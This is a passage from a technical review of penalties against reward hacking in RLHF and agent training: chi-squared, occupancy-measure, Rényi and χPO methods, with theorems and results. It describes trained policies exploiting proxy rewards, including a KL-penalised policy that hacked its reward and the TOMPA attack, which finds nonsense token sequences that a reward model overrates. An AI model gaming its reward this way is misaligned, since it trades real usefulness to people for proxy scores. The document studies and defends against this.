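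The chi-squared penalty is still much better than KL in case (c) if the error has a cap, as it would in a real reward model. If clipping caps the error at one million, the chi-squared budget limits the rise in average error to about 20, while a KL budget of 0.1 allows a rise of at least 6,800.

The penalty's strength depends on r, so setting it requires knowing how large the proxy's variance is, not just that it is finite. For example, a proxy might equal the true reward, which has variance 1, except on one output in a million, chosen at random, where it is 1,000 too high. These rare outputs double the proxy's variance and lower its correlation with the true reward from 1 to 0.71. A sample of 10,000 outputs has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. A developer who estimated r from such a sample would almost always get 1, and the formula for λ would then set the penalty to zero.

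The penalty also limits useful rare behaviour. A skill that the reference policy shows once in a million outputs can rise to only 0.03 per cent of outputs within the budget, just like the harmful event in case (a). Making that skill appear half the time requires a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, but only about 6 nats of KL divergence. A tight chi-squared budget therefore suits a reference policy that is already capable, because it leaves little room to teach an agent something it almost never does.

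### Why the penalty falls on visited states

The usual penalty in RLHF compares the action probabilities of the trained policy and the reference policy in each situation and averages the differences. In a long task, small differences in action can add up to a large difference in outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator in which an agent controls a diabetic patient's insulin and the proxy reward takes the cost of insulin into account. One policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's typical glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range.

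The occupancy measure reflects this drift because it is a distribution over states as well as actions. It weights the state and action at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor just below 1, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A policy's discounted reward is then an average over its occupancy measure, so the identity and the theorem also apply to agents.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence penalty on action probabilities alone, including KL and chi-squared, can give the same guarantee, even if the divergence is scaled by a strictly increasing function. In their counterexample, an agent can move from a good state to a bad state and can't return. The proxy rewards the bad state and penalizes the good one, while the rest of the environment keeps the proxy r-correlated overall.

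Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the good state at each step. A policy with a 2 per cent chance of leaving has an action KL divergence of only 0.004 nats in that state, but it raises the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states from a half to two-thirds. With a longer horizon, the difference in actions can be made as small as desired while the shift in visited states stays about the same size.

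For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same because the whole answer counts as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train language models on multi-turn conversations and tasks that involve tools.

Comparing the probabilities of whole trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions, would also capture accumulated effects. But over independent steps, chi-squared divergence compounds because the factors 1 + χ² multiply, whereas KL divergences add. A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 per step becomes 1.01^1,000 − 1, or about 21,000, after 1,000 steps, while the total KL divergence is at most 10 nats. Keeping the total chi-squared divergence within 0.1 would limit each step to about 0.0001.

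The occupancy measure avoids this compounding. If the steps are independent and the policy shifts all of them in the same way, its chi-squared divergence stays at 0.01. But penalizing this divergence protects only rewards that belong to individual states and actions. When the reward depends on the complete sequence, as with a score for a finished text, the penalty has to apply to the whole sequence. The divergence then compounds again, and a modest change to each of 1,000 tokens can make it very large.

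### Estimating the divergence

A language model reports the probability of each answer, but nobody can read off how often an agent will visit a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Trained perfectly, it outputs log w. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

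1. Run both policies and record the states and actions they visit.
2. Train the discriminator d to tell the two sets of records apart.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the new policy's records.
4. Subtract λ · (exp(d) − 1)/√χ² from each proxy reward and update the policy with PPO.

The exponential makes the estimate unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty on each state and action and discard the top and bottom 1 per cent of values when they estimate the divergence. Without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. Raising or lowering the clipping level tenfold made little difference in their environments.

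These fixes weaken the method where heavy tails matter. Once the penalty on a state reaches the ceiling, a higher ratio does not increase it, so a large enough proxy error outweighs it. At the limit in case (a), the harmful event makes up 0.03 per cent of outputs but accounts for nearly all of the chi-squared divergence, and trimming 1 per cent would remove it from the estimate. The experiments test an approximation to the exact penalty described by the theorem.

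### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the lockdown level, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the glucose simulator, the true reward is patient health, while the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The RLHF experiment trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward.

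The reference policy for traffic imitates a standard model of human driving, the one for glucose imitates a conventional insulin controller, and the one for the pandemic imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. The table gives each method's median true reward (higher is better) over five runs with its best penalty coefficient.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
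|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
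| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below its reference policy in true reward. The clearest result is that penalizing visited states worked better than penalizing actions alone. In the glucose simulator, neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the action penalties also left true reward roughly unchanged.

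The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. When the penalty covered states and actions, chi-squared did better than KL in all four environments, but only narrowly in glucose and traffic. KL on states alone gave the best pandemic result, and chi-squared on states alone barely helped in traffic.

In RLHF, where the action and occupancy penalties coincide, chi-squared and KL gave similar median rewards, but the KL runs were less reliable. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the five chi-squared policies beat the reference policy on 52 to 54 per cent of prompts. The five KL policies ranged from 12 to 54 per cent because one of them hacked its reward. Chi-squared was also easier to tune. Its median true reward exceeded the reference policy's at five of the nine coefficients tested, compared with two of nine for KL.

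These comparisons use the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe. None of the experiments varied the tail of the proxy error, so they are stronger evidence for penalizing visited states than for any claim about heavy tails.

### Optimizing for the worst correlated reward

A correlation of r with the proxy leaves many possible true rewards. ORPO trains on the proxy itself and relies on the penalty to cover the difference. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy to do well under the worst of these possible rewards:

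maximize over π the minimum of J(π, R) over all R whose correlation with the proxy is r.

They fix the mean and variance of R under the reference policy, since otherwise the minimum would have no limit. They also solve the inner problem exactly. In standard deviations, every possible true reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some variable U that has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The worst U is low wherever the policy's density ratio is higher than its pursuit of the proxy explains. If P is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the result is

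worst-case true gain = r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

In the earlier example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 now guarantees a true gain of 0.46 instead of 0.375. A proxy gain of 1, the most this divergence allows, guarantees 0.8 instead of 0.5. Both formulas cross zero at the same proxy gain, √((1 − r²)χ²), so they guarantee that the same policies are no worse than the reference policy. The new formula gives a larger guaranteed gain for those policies. It still needs finite variance, so it doesn't help in case (c).

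Liu and colleagues also criticize how ORPO works in practice. Its discriminator gets only a few updates in each round of training, so it underestimates large ratios, and in the traffic simulator the trained policy visits states and actions that the reference policy never does. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward there, so the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low. They train the discriminator for longer, but their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

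They reran ORPO in the same five environments and compared it with their max-min method. The worst-case gains below are in standard deviations, use the value of r chosen for each environment, and exclude states and actions the reference policy never visited.

| Environment | True reward: reference policy | ORPO | Max-min | Worst-case gain: ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
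| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Max-min, which optimizes worst-case reward, did better than ORPO on that measure in every environment. Its true reward was higher than ORPO's in two environments and lower in three. To separate the discriminator's effect from the objective's, Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO with the longer discriminator training, which makes the penalty more accurate. Worst-case reward improved in all four environments where they tried this, but true reward fell in traffic and the gridworld.

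Every worst-case gain in the table is negative, so at these values of r neither theorem guarantees that any of the policies beats its reference policy. In traffic, where r was 0.3, ORPO's worst-case gain implies an estimated chi-squared divergence of about 400 million, and max-min's implies about 80,000. Nine of the ten policies did beat their reference policies on the true reward. So the penalties helped, but these results give little reason to attribute the improvement to the guarantee.

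The choice of r remains a weak point of both methods. Liu and colleagues choose the value that gives the best worst-case gain, which doesn't require the true reward, but the results are sensitive to r. They tried nine values in the traffic environment, and at seven of them the max-min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy. ORPO with matching coefficients did so at two. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample with known true rewards and using the low end of the confidence interval, but a sample of ordinary size would still miss the one-in-a-million errors described above.

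Knowing more about the true reward can make the worst case less extreme. A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. When the possible rewards used only the proxy's features, the policies it trained had positive worst-case gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues instead used the true reward's features, which include commuting time and the political cost of lockdowns, the gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee of a positive gain therefore held only if the designers had listed every important feature.

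## Rényi penalties and matching the penalty to the tail

A chi-squared budget does not limit the average error in case (c), but a budget on a Rényi divergence of high enough order can. Zhang and colleagues prove that any order above 1 is enough for sub-Weibull rewards. For Pareto errors, the order has to rise as the tail gets heavier, and case (c) needs an order above 3.

### Sub-Weibull tails

A random variable X is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if, for some scale K,

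P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ) for every t ≥ 0.

With θ = 2, the tail is at most as heavy as a normal distribution's, and with θ = 1, it is at most as heavy as an exponential distribution's. A smaller θ allows heavier tails.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how KL divergence fails for heavy tails. A selector sees n independent draws from a Weibull distribution with shape parameter θ below 1. It picks the largest draw with probability ε and otherwise picks one at random. The KL divergence between this rule and choosing at random is roughly ε log n, so setting ε = c / log n keeps it near c, however large n is. But the largest draw is around (log n)^(1/θ), so the average value of the chosen draw grows without bound, at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1).

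With θ = 1/2 and c = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Number of draws n | Chance of picking the largest | Rise in mean | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.7% | 1.5 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 10^100 | 0.04% | 23 | 0.10 | 215 |

The change produces little KL divergence, but the order-2 divergence grows with n, so a limit on the order-2 divergence would exclude the selector. If the draws were exponential, the same selector would raise the mean by only about 0.1.

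### The optimal policy under a Rényi limit

Lemma 5.1 of the same paper finds the policy with the highest average reward r among those within a Rényi budget of order α. If the budget is large enough, the policy simply puts all its probability on the best outputs. Otherwise the density ratio of the best policy is

w(y) proportional to max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the threshold t is such that the policy uses its whole budget.

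The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which reduce the problem to choosing w separately for each output to maximize (r − t)·w − λ·w^α. Setting the derivative to zero gives r − t = αλ·w^(α − 1), and solving for w gives the power in the formula. If r is below t, the best choice is w = 0. With a KL penalty, w log w replaces w^α, and the solution is proportional to exp(r/λ).

Suppose one output scores 1 point above the threshold and another scores 100 points above it. The second output's ratio is 100 times the first's at order 2, but only 4.6 times the first's at order 4. Under a KL penalty with λ = 1, it is e^99 (about 10^43) times the first's.

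Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at t with limiting the influence of extreme rewards. That seems wrong to me, because the truncation removes only outputs with low rewards. High rewards have less influence because the power grows much more slowly than the exponential.

Before the formula was used in RLHF, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) derived it in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* for problems such as forecasting the wind speed that a skyscraper must withstand. They ask how bad an extreme event could be if the statistical model of it is slightly wrong. The model corresponds to the reference policy, and the worst nearby alternative to the optimized policy. At order 2, the ratio rises linearly above the threshold, which is the chi-squared solution behind χPO.

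### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues states that for every policy π,

J(π, r) − J(π₀, r) ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · [ D_α + C_αθ ]^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where J is the average reward on a given prompt and D_α is the Rényi divergence of π from π₀. The other symbols are:

- θ is the sub-Weibull parameter of the reward under the reference policy. The exponent 1/θ means that the limit grows faster with the budget when the tail is heavier.
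- C is the scale of the reward: the smallest K for which the average of exp((|r − mean|/K)^θ) under the reference policy is at most 2.
- C_αθ is a constant from the proof that depends only on α and θ.

The theorem holds for any order above 1. They prove a similar limit for best-of-n sampling.

The theorem shows that a limit exists, but the limit is very loose. For θ = 1/2 and order 2, the conditions in the proof make C_αθ at least 9.1. For a reward with a Weibull distribution and θ = 1/2, C is about 5, and a budget of 0.1 limits the rise in average reward to about 1,700. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit of about 1.5 for the same reward and budget. Nearly all of the 1,700 comes from the constants, so the theorem's limit is almost as high for a policy that hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues list the sharpness of their constants as an open question.

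In RLHF, r is the proxy reward, so the theorem also doesn't bound the true reward. It rules out the unlimited proxy reward of catastrophic Goodhart, but the true reward could still fall while the proxy reward rises to its limit. The proof works for any quantity with a sub-Weibull tail under the reference policy, so we can apply it to the proxy error instead. The true reward then rises by at least the gain in proxy reward minus the limit on error, but with constants this large, that lower bound would rarely be positive.

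### Matching the order to a Pareto tail

Zhang and colleagues give no limit for Pareto errors, which are never sub-Weibull, but we can derive one from Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz. Let β = α/(α − 1). For an error X that is never negative,

average under π of X = average under π₀ of w·X ≤ (average of w^α)^(1/α) × (average of X^β)^(1/β),

with both averages on the right taken under the reference policy. The first factor equals exp(D_α/β), so the budget limits it. The second factor is finite for a Pareto error only if β is below the tail index. A Rényi budget of order α therefore limits the average error when

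α/(α − 1) < a.

Order 2 requires a tail index above 2, which is the finite-variance condition for the chi-squared penalty. More generally, a tail index a requires an order α > a/(a − 1). An index of 3 requires an order above 1.5, an index of 1.5 an order above 3, and an index of 1.1 an order above 11. As the index approaches 1, where the mean error becomes infinite, the required order grows without limit. Sub-Weibull errors have finite moments of every order, so any Rényi order above 1 is enough, in agreement with Theorem 5.2.

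No weaker condition would work. In case (c), a policy can have a density ratio proportional to X^0.6. Its order-2 divergence is finite because it depends on the average of X^1.2, and 1.2 is below the index of 1.5. Its average error is infinite because it depends on the average of X^1.6. A second policy that follows this one very rarely and otherwise follows the reference policy can have a divergence as small as we like, but its average error is still infinite.

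Blanchet and Murthy reach the same threshold by studying the tail directly. They prove that within a Rényi budget of order α, whatever its size, the index of a power-law tail can fall from a to a(α − 1)/α, but essentially no lower. The average stays finite if the new index is above 1, which is the Hölder condition rearranged. In case (c), the index can fall to 0.75 with order 2, but only to 1.125 with order 4.

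They find that when the reference tail is a power law, any KL budget, however small, allows tails that fall only as a power of log x. They describe such worst-case analyses as "neither useful nor interesting". *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) extends the analysis to a wide class of divergences. Its general formula also gives the √(0.1q) rule for an event of small probability q under the chi-squared budget.

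Now take order 4 with a budget of 0.1. In case (c), β is 4/3, and the average of X^(4/3) is 1.5/(1.5 − 4/3) = 9. The average error is therefore at most

exp(0.075) × 9^(3/4) ≈ 1.08 × 5.20 ≈ 5.6,

compared with 3 under the reference policy. Hölder's inequality is slightly loose here. Putting the error in place of the reward in Lemma 5.1 gives the exact worst case, an average error of about 5.2.

In case (a), with q equal to one in a million, the highest probability p for the harmful event solves

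p^4/q^3 + (1 − p)^4/(1 − q)^3 = exp(0.3),

which gives p of about 0.0024 per cent, a 24-fold increase. The table compares the worst cases across orders, each with a budget of 0.1.

| Order | Index must be above | Case (a): highest probability | Case (b): rise in mean error | Case (c): rise in mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | no index is enough | 1.2% | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.28 | no limit |
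| 3 | 1.5 | 0.006% | 0.19 | no limit |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.0024% | 0.16 | 2.2 |

(An order-2 Rényi divergence of 0.1 is a chi-squared divergence of 0.105, so case (b) allows slightly more here than under the chi-squared budget of 0.1.)

The average error in case (c) still has no limit at order 3, because a limit requires an index above 1.5 and case (c)'s index is exactly 1.5. At order 4 the average error has a limit even without the cap on the error that was needed with the chi-squared budget.

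A higher order also limits useful rare behaviour more tightly. At order 4, the probability of a one-in-a-million skill can rise by no more than the same 24-fold limit that applies to the harmful event in case (a). This is a reason not to choose a very high order just to be safe.

The best order depends on the tail index, which is hard to estimate because it describes errors rarer than any in the data. Birghila and colleagues call estimating it "notoriously difficult". Zhang and colleagues leave choosing the order from data to future work. Blanchet and Murthy suggest basing the order on a confidence interval for the estimated tail. For training a policy, the cautious choice would be an order that suits the lowest index in the interval. If the interval ran from 1.5 to 4, the order would have to exceed 3. If the interval reached down to 1, no order would be certain to work.

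### A fixed penalty is weaker than a budget

Theorem 5.2 and the Hölder limit are useful only if the divergence stays within a budget. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead subtract λ·D_α from the reward, with λ fixed. A short derivation shows that this penalty does not preserve the guarantee at any order α when the proxy reward X is heavy-tailed.

A policy that draws only from the reference policy's outputs that score above x has a density ratio of 1/P(X > x) on those outputs and zero elsewhere. Its Rényi divergence from the reference policy is therefore log(1/P(X > x)) for every order. The policy's average reward is above x. By the definition of a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > x)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of x, so the penalized reward grows without limit as x rises.

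For example, suppose the reward has the same distribution as the error in case (c) and x is one million. The divergence is then about 21 nats and the average reward is 3 million. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts about 21 from that average.

The weakness comes from the logarithm in Rényi divergence. Penalizing the average of w^α directly removes this weakness, because by Hölder's inequality the penalized reward is then bounded above whenever α/(α − 1) is below the tail index. Another solution is to adjust λ during training to keep the divergence within a budget. This adjustment made catastrophic Goodhart more likely with KL divergence, but with a Rényi divergence of high enough order it would enforce the budget required for the guarantee.

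As with the KL theorems, training may never find such a policy.

### Experiments with artificially heavy tails

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on chat data and then trained it with GRPO. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward. A stronger 1.7-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward, and training never used its scores. They tried every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10 with λ = 1, trained for up to 1,500 steps, and tested the policy on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

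Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiments made the tails heavy artificially. They rescaled the proxy scores, then raised each score's absolute value to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At power 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The answers keep their ranking, but a few extreme scores dominate training. If the original scores have Gaussian tails, the powers 6, 8 and 10 give sub-Weibull rewards with θ of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

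With the KL penalty and a power above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off, and gains in proxy reward still came with gains in that score.

The results are encouraging, but I doubt that the comparison isolates the effect of the order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases, so with the same λ, the penalty for a given change of policy is at least as large at order 4 as under KL. The higher orders may have done better partly because they kept the policy closer to the reference, and a KL penalty with a larger λ might also have prevented the collapse. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each penalty at its best coefficient.

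The artificial tails also make the test easier than case (c). The transformed rewards are still sub-Weibull, so the experiment doesn't test whether the order needs to match a Pareto index. The power transformation also preserves the ranking, so a developer could undo it by taking the corresponding root of each score. That isn't possible when a reward model overrates a bad answer.

The stronger reward model used as the judge is also a learned model. Zhang and colleagues report that it correlates better with human judgments than the proxy does, but it may share some of the proxy's mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake would look successful.

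The divergence is also hard to measure. It was estimated on only 16 prompts during evaluation, and a sample that small is likely to miss the rare, very large probability ratios that high-order Rényi divergences depend on.

As a check on the power transformation, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with random Weibull noise added to the proxy reward, with shape parameters from 0.2 to 0.5. The stronger model's score again rose and levelled off at orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They didn't run KL in this check, so it doesn't show that KL would have done worse. The noise also averages zero for every answer, so it makes training less steady without giving the policy any answer that the proxy consistently overrates.

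### The token-space attack

The last experiment tests for heavy tails that were not added deliberately. Kwa and colleagues had suggested that better optimization methods might find heavy-tailed rewards in open reward models. Zhang and colleagues used an attack called TOMPA, which trains a policy to find token sequences that a reward model scores too highly, even if the text is nonsense. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. The attack passes the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model. The two models use different token IDs, so the reward model receives different text from what the policy wrote.

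They trained on 5,000 prompts with KL and with Rényi orders 2 and 4, again with λ = 1. A third model, a reward model from OpenAssistant, scored the same text as the target. Under KL, the target's reward kept rising while the third model's score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise together and then stabilize. The upper tail of the target's rewards was heaviest under KL and lightest at order 4.

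This is better evidence than the power transformation that large errors can arise in a real reward model, but it is less informative about their tail index. Zhang and colleagues compared the rewards with a normal distribution, and even a light-tailed exponential distribution would look heavy in that comparison. They also measured the rewards of policies in training, whereas Theorem 5.2 and the Hölder condition depend on the tail under the reference policy. The third model's score is hard to interpret too, because two reward models can agree about scrambled text that is useless to a reader.

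## Chi-squared preference optimization and its guarantee

Laidlaw et al. and Zhang et al. subtract their penalties from an explicit proxy reward. Huang et al. instead build a chi-squared penalty into χ²-preference optimization (χPO), which needs no separate reward model. They prove that its policy does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover well. The proof addresses coverage error. It assumes that the labels reflect the true reward and that this reward is bounded, so it does not apply to misspecification or the heavy tails of cases (b) and (c).

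### From comparisons to a policy

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 5 gives 99.3 per cent. Large differences are hard to estimate from comparisons, because distinguishing a difference of 5 from one of 6 means detecting whether the higher-reward answer loses 0.7 per cent of the time or 0.25 per cent.

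Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two stages of RLHF into one. With a KL penalty of strength β (the λ of earlier sections), the best policy for a reward r has a density ratio w(y) proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Read backwards, this means that

r(y) = β log w(y) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Every policy therefore implies a reward function, and the constant cancels in a comparison. DPO substitutes this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model and looks for the policy that maximizes the sum, over all labelled pairs, of

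log σ( β log w(y⁺) − β log w(y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The result is the same policy that RLHF would find if it fitted a reward model to the same pairs and then optimized it perfectly under a KL penalty. It also inherits any mistakes in that reward.

### The χPO objective

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a mixture, half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. As a function of the ratio, the mixture charges ½(w − 1)² + w log w, averaged under the reference policy. The derivative of this charge is w + log w, so the best policy now satisfies

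r(y) = β (w(y) + log w(y)) + a constant.

χPO is DPO with log w replaced by this new link function, φ(w) = w + log w. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to lie between −2R_max and 2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible true reward.

The mixture includes a KL term to keep every ratio w positive. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy can give some outputs zero probability, and a ratio of zero doesn't show how low an output's reward is. The KL term prevents this because log w goes to minus infinity as w approaches zero. Its weight can be any positive number up to 1 without changing the guarantee by more than a constant.

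The chi-squared part limits how fast the ratio grows with the reward. The best policy under the mixed penalty has a ratio of at most about 1 + R_max/β, whereas under the KL penalty it can reach about exp(R_max/β). Suppose the harmful event in case (a), which has probability one in a million, has a learned reward 1 point higher than everything else. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty produces it 99.8 per cent of the time. Under the mixed penalty, its probability rises only 18-fold, to 0.0018 per cent.

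DPO could also hold the rise to 18-fold with a larger β, about 0.35, but it would then learn less from common answers. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer half the time, and that answer really is 0.1 points better than the alternatives. DPO with β = 0.35 raises its probability to 57 per cent, while χPO with β = 0.05 raises it to 74 per cent.

### Covering one good policy

A policy's coverage coefficient is 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. A policy that always gives the same answer has a coefficient of 2 if the reference policy gives that answer half the time, and a million if the reference policy gives it one time in a million. A policy that reproduces only the best 1 per cent of the reference policy's answers has a coefficient of 100.

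An algorithm that treats its learned reward as accurate generally needs more comparisons as the largest concentrability coefficient of any policy that training could produce grows. Researchers call this dependence all-policy concentrability, and for a language model it would require impractically many comparisons. For example, a policy that always wrote the highest-scoring text from Kwa and colleagues' attack on a reward model would have a coefficient of about 10^582.

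Single-policy concentrability requires much less data. The number of comparisons the algorithm needs to nearly match a good policy π* grows with the coefficient of π* alone, however badly the data cover everything else. Nobody has to know π* in advance. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so the trained policy should never be much worse than the reference.

Even so, the condition becomes harder to meet for long answers. Huang and colleagues treat the whole answer as one action, so the chi-squared divergence compounds with each token.

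### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 rests on four assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward between 0 and R_max.
- The reference policy generates both answers in every pair, independently.
- The candidate policies include the one that is best for the true reward under the mixed penalty. This assumption goes by the name of realizability.
- For every candidate policy, the implicit rewards of any two answers to the same prompt differ by at most V_max, a number no smaller than R_max.

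Training must also find the exact maximum of the χPO objective. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π* at once,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · [ V e^(2R) √(C·L/n) + β·C + V² e^(4R) L / (β·n) ].

Here J is the average true reward, C is the coverage coefficient of π*, n is the number of comparisons, and c is a fixed constant. R and V are short for R_max and V_max. L is log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies.

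The second term is large when the penalty is too strong, and the third is large when it is too weak. With the best β for a given π*, all three terms shrink in proportion to √(C/n), so halving the error bound takes four times as many comparisons. That β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. Making β proportional to 1/√n avoids the need to know C, but gives a bound proportional to C/√n.

The error bound depends much more strongly on R_max. Raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound by at least e^8, or about 3,000, and the number of comparisons needed by about 9 million. Huang and colleagues regard this as a feature of the Bradley–Terry model that all earlier work shares. It arises because a comparison provides little information about large differences in reward.

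The constants are large too. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, a coefficient of 2, 1,000 candidate policies and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound on the loss, using the constant in the appendix, falls below 1 only after about 20 million comparisons. No policy could lose more than 1 anyway. A real language model has vastly more candidates, and counting every setting of a billion 16-bit weights would make L about 11 billion instead of 10. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying which quantities matter and how the error scales with them, but it does not certify any particular training run.

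The assumption about V_max amounts to capping every candidate policy's ratios at about V_max/β. Huang and colleagues argue that this is not circular, because the best policy under the mixed penalty already respects such a cap, so excluding policies that break it loses nothing. The best policy under a KL penalty can have ratios near exp(R_max/β), so the same cap would exclude the policy that DPO is meant to find.

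They also prove a version for ordinary RLHF, with a separate reward model and an explicit chi-squared penalty, that does not depend on V_max. This version replaces the penalty term w with w/(1 + ηw), which levels off at 1/η. The theorem allows η up to β/(8R_max), so the penalty on an output, after multiplying by β, levels off at 8R_max or higher, well above any possible reward. ORPO's clipped penalty has no such guarantee because its proxy errors can exceed the penalty's ceiling.

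### How the proof works

Let ε² be the average squared error of the learned reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. Standard results on maximum likelihood imply that ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average error under any other policy by about ε times the square root of that policy's coverage coefficient.

On its own, this gives a poor guarantee, since the trained policy might have a huge coefficient. Huang and colleagues get around this by showing that the χPO policy is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward minus the mixed penalty. By that measure, it scores at least as high as π*. The true loss can then come only from underrating π* or overrating π̂, which gives, up to constants,

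J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C + βC + ε√Ĉ − βĈ/2,

where Ĉ is the coefficient of the trained policy. The last two terms together never exceed ε²/(2β), whatever Ĉ is. If the policy moves far from the reference, its reward estimate becomes less reliable, but the penalty grows faster than the possible error.

A KL penalty can't do this, because it is at most β log Ĉ. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.05 and Ĉ = 1,000,000, the possible error is 10. The KL penalty subtracts at most 0.7, while the chi-squared penalty subtracts about 25,000.

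This is pessimism without an explicit estimate of uncertainty. The policy's own ratio stands in for how little the data say about an output.

### An example where every DPO coefficient fails

Huang and colleagues construct a problem where even a careful choice of β can't keep DPO from failing. It has two equally common prompts. For both, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, two rare answers with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is again the number of comparisons, and a poor answer the rest of the time.

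For the first prompt, the safe answer is better than all the others by log 2/(2 log n), or about 0.04 when n is 10,000. For the second prompt, the safe answer is worth 0.5, one of two rare answers is worth 1, and every other answer is worth 0. The algorithm knows that one of the two rare answers is worth 1, but not which. In about 37 per cent of datasets, neither rare answer appears for the second prompt, so the data fit both possibilities equally well. In the worst case, the algorithm then picks the wrong one.

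If β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO gives the worthless rare answer about half the probability or more on the second prompt. If β is larger, DPO picks the better answer on the first prompt at most two-thirds of the time, because the margin is too small to overcome the penalty. χPO can use a much smaller β, which is enough to learn the small margin, without moving far towards the rare answer. In these unlucky datasets, the smallest loss that any β can achieve, compared with always giving the safe answer, is:

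| Comparisons n | Loss with DPO, best β | Loss with χPO, best β |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

A hundred times more data only about halves DPO's loss. Huang and colleagues prove that it can't shrink faster than 1/log n.
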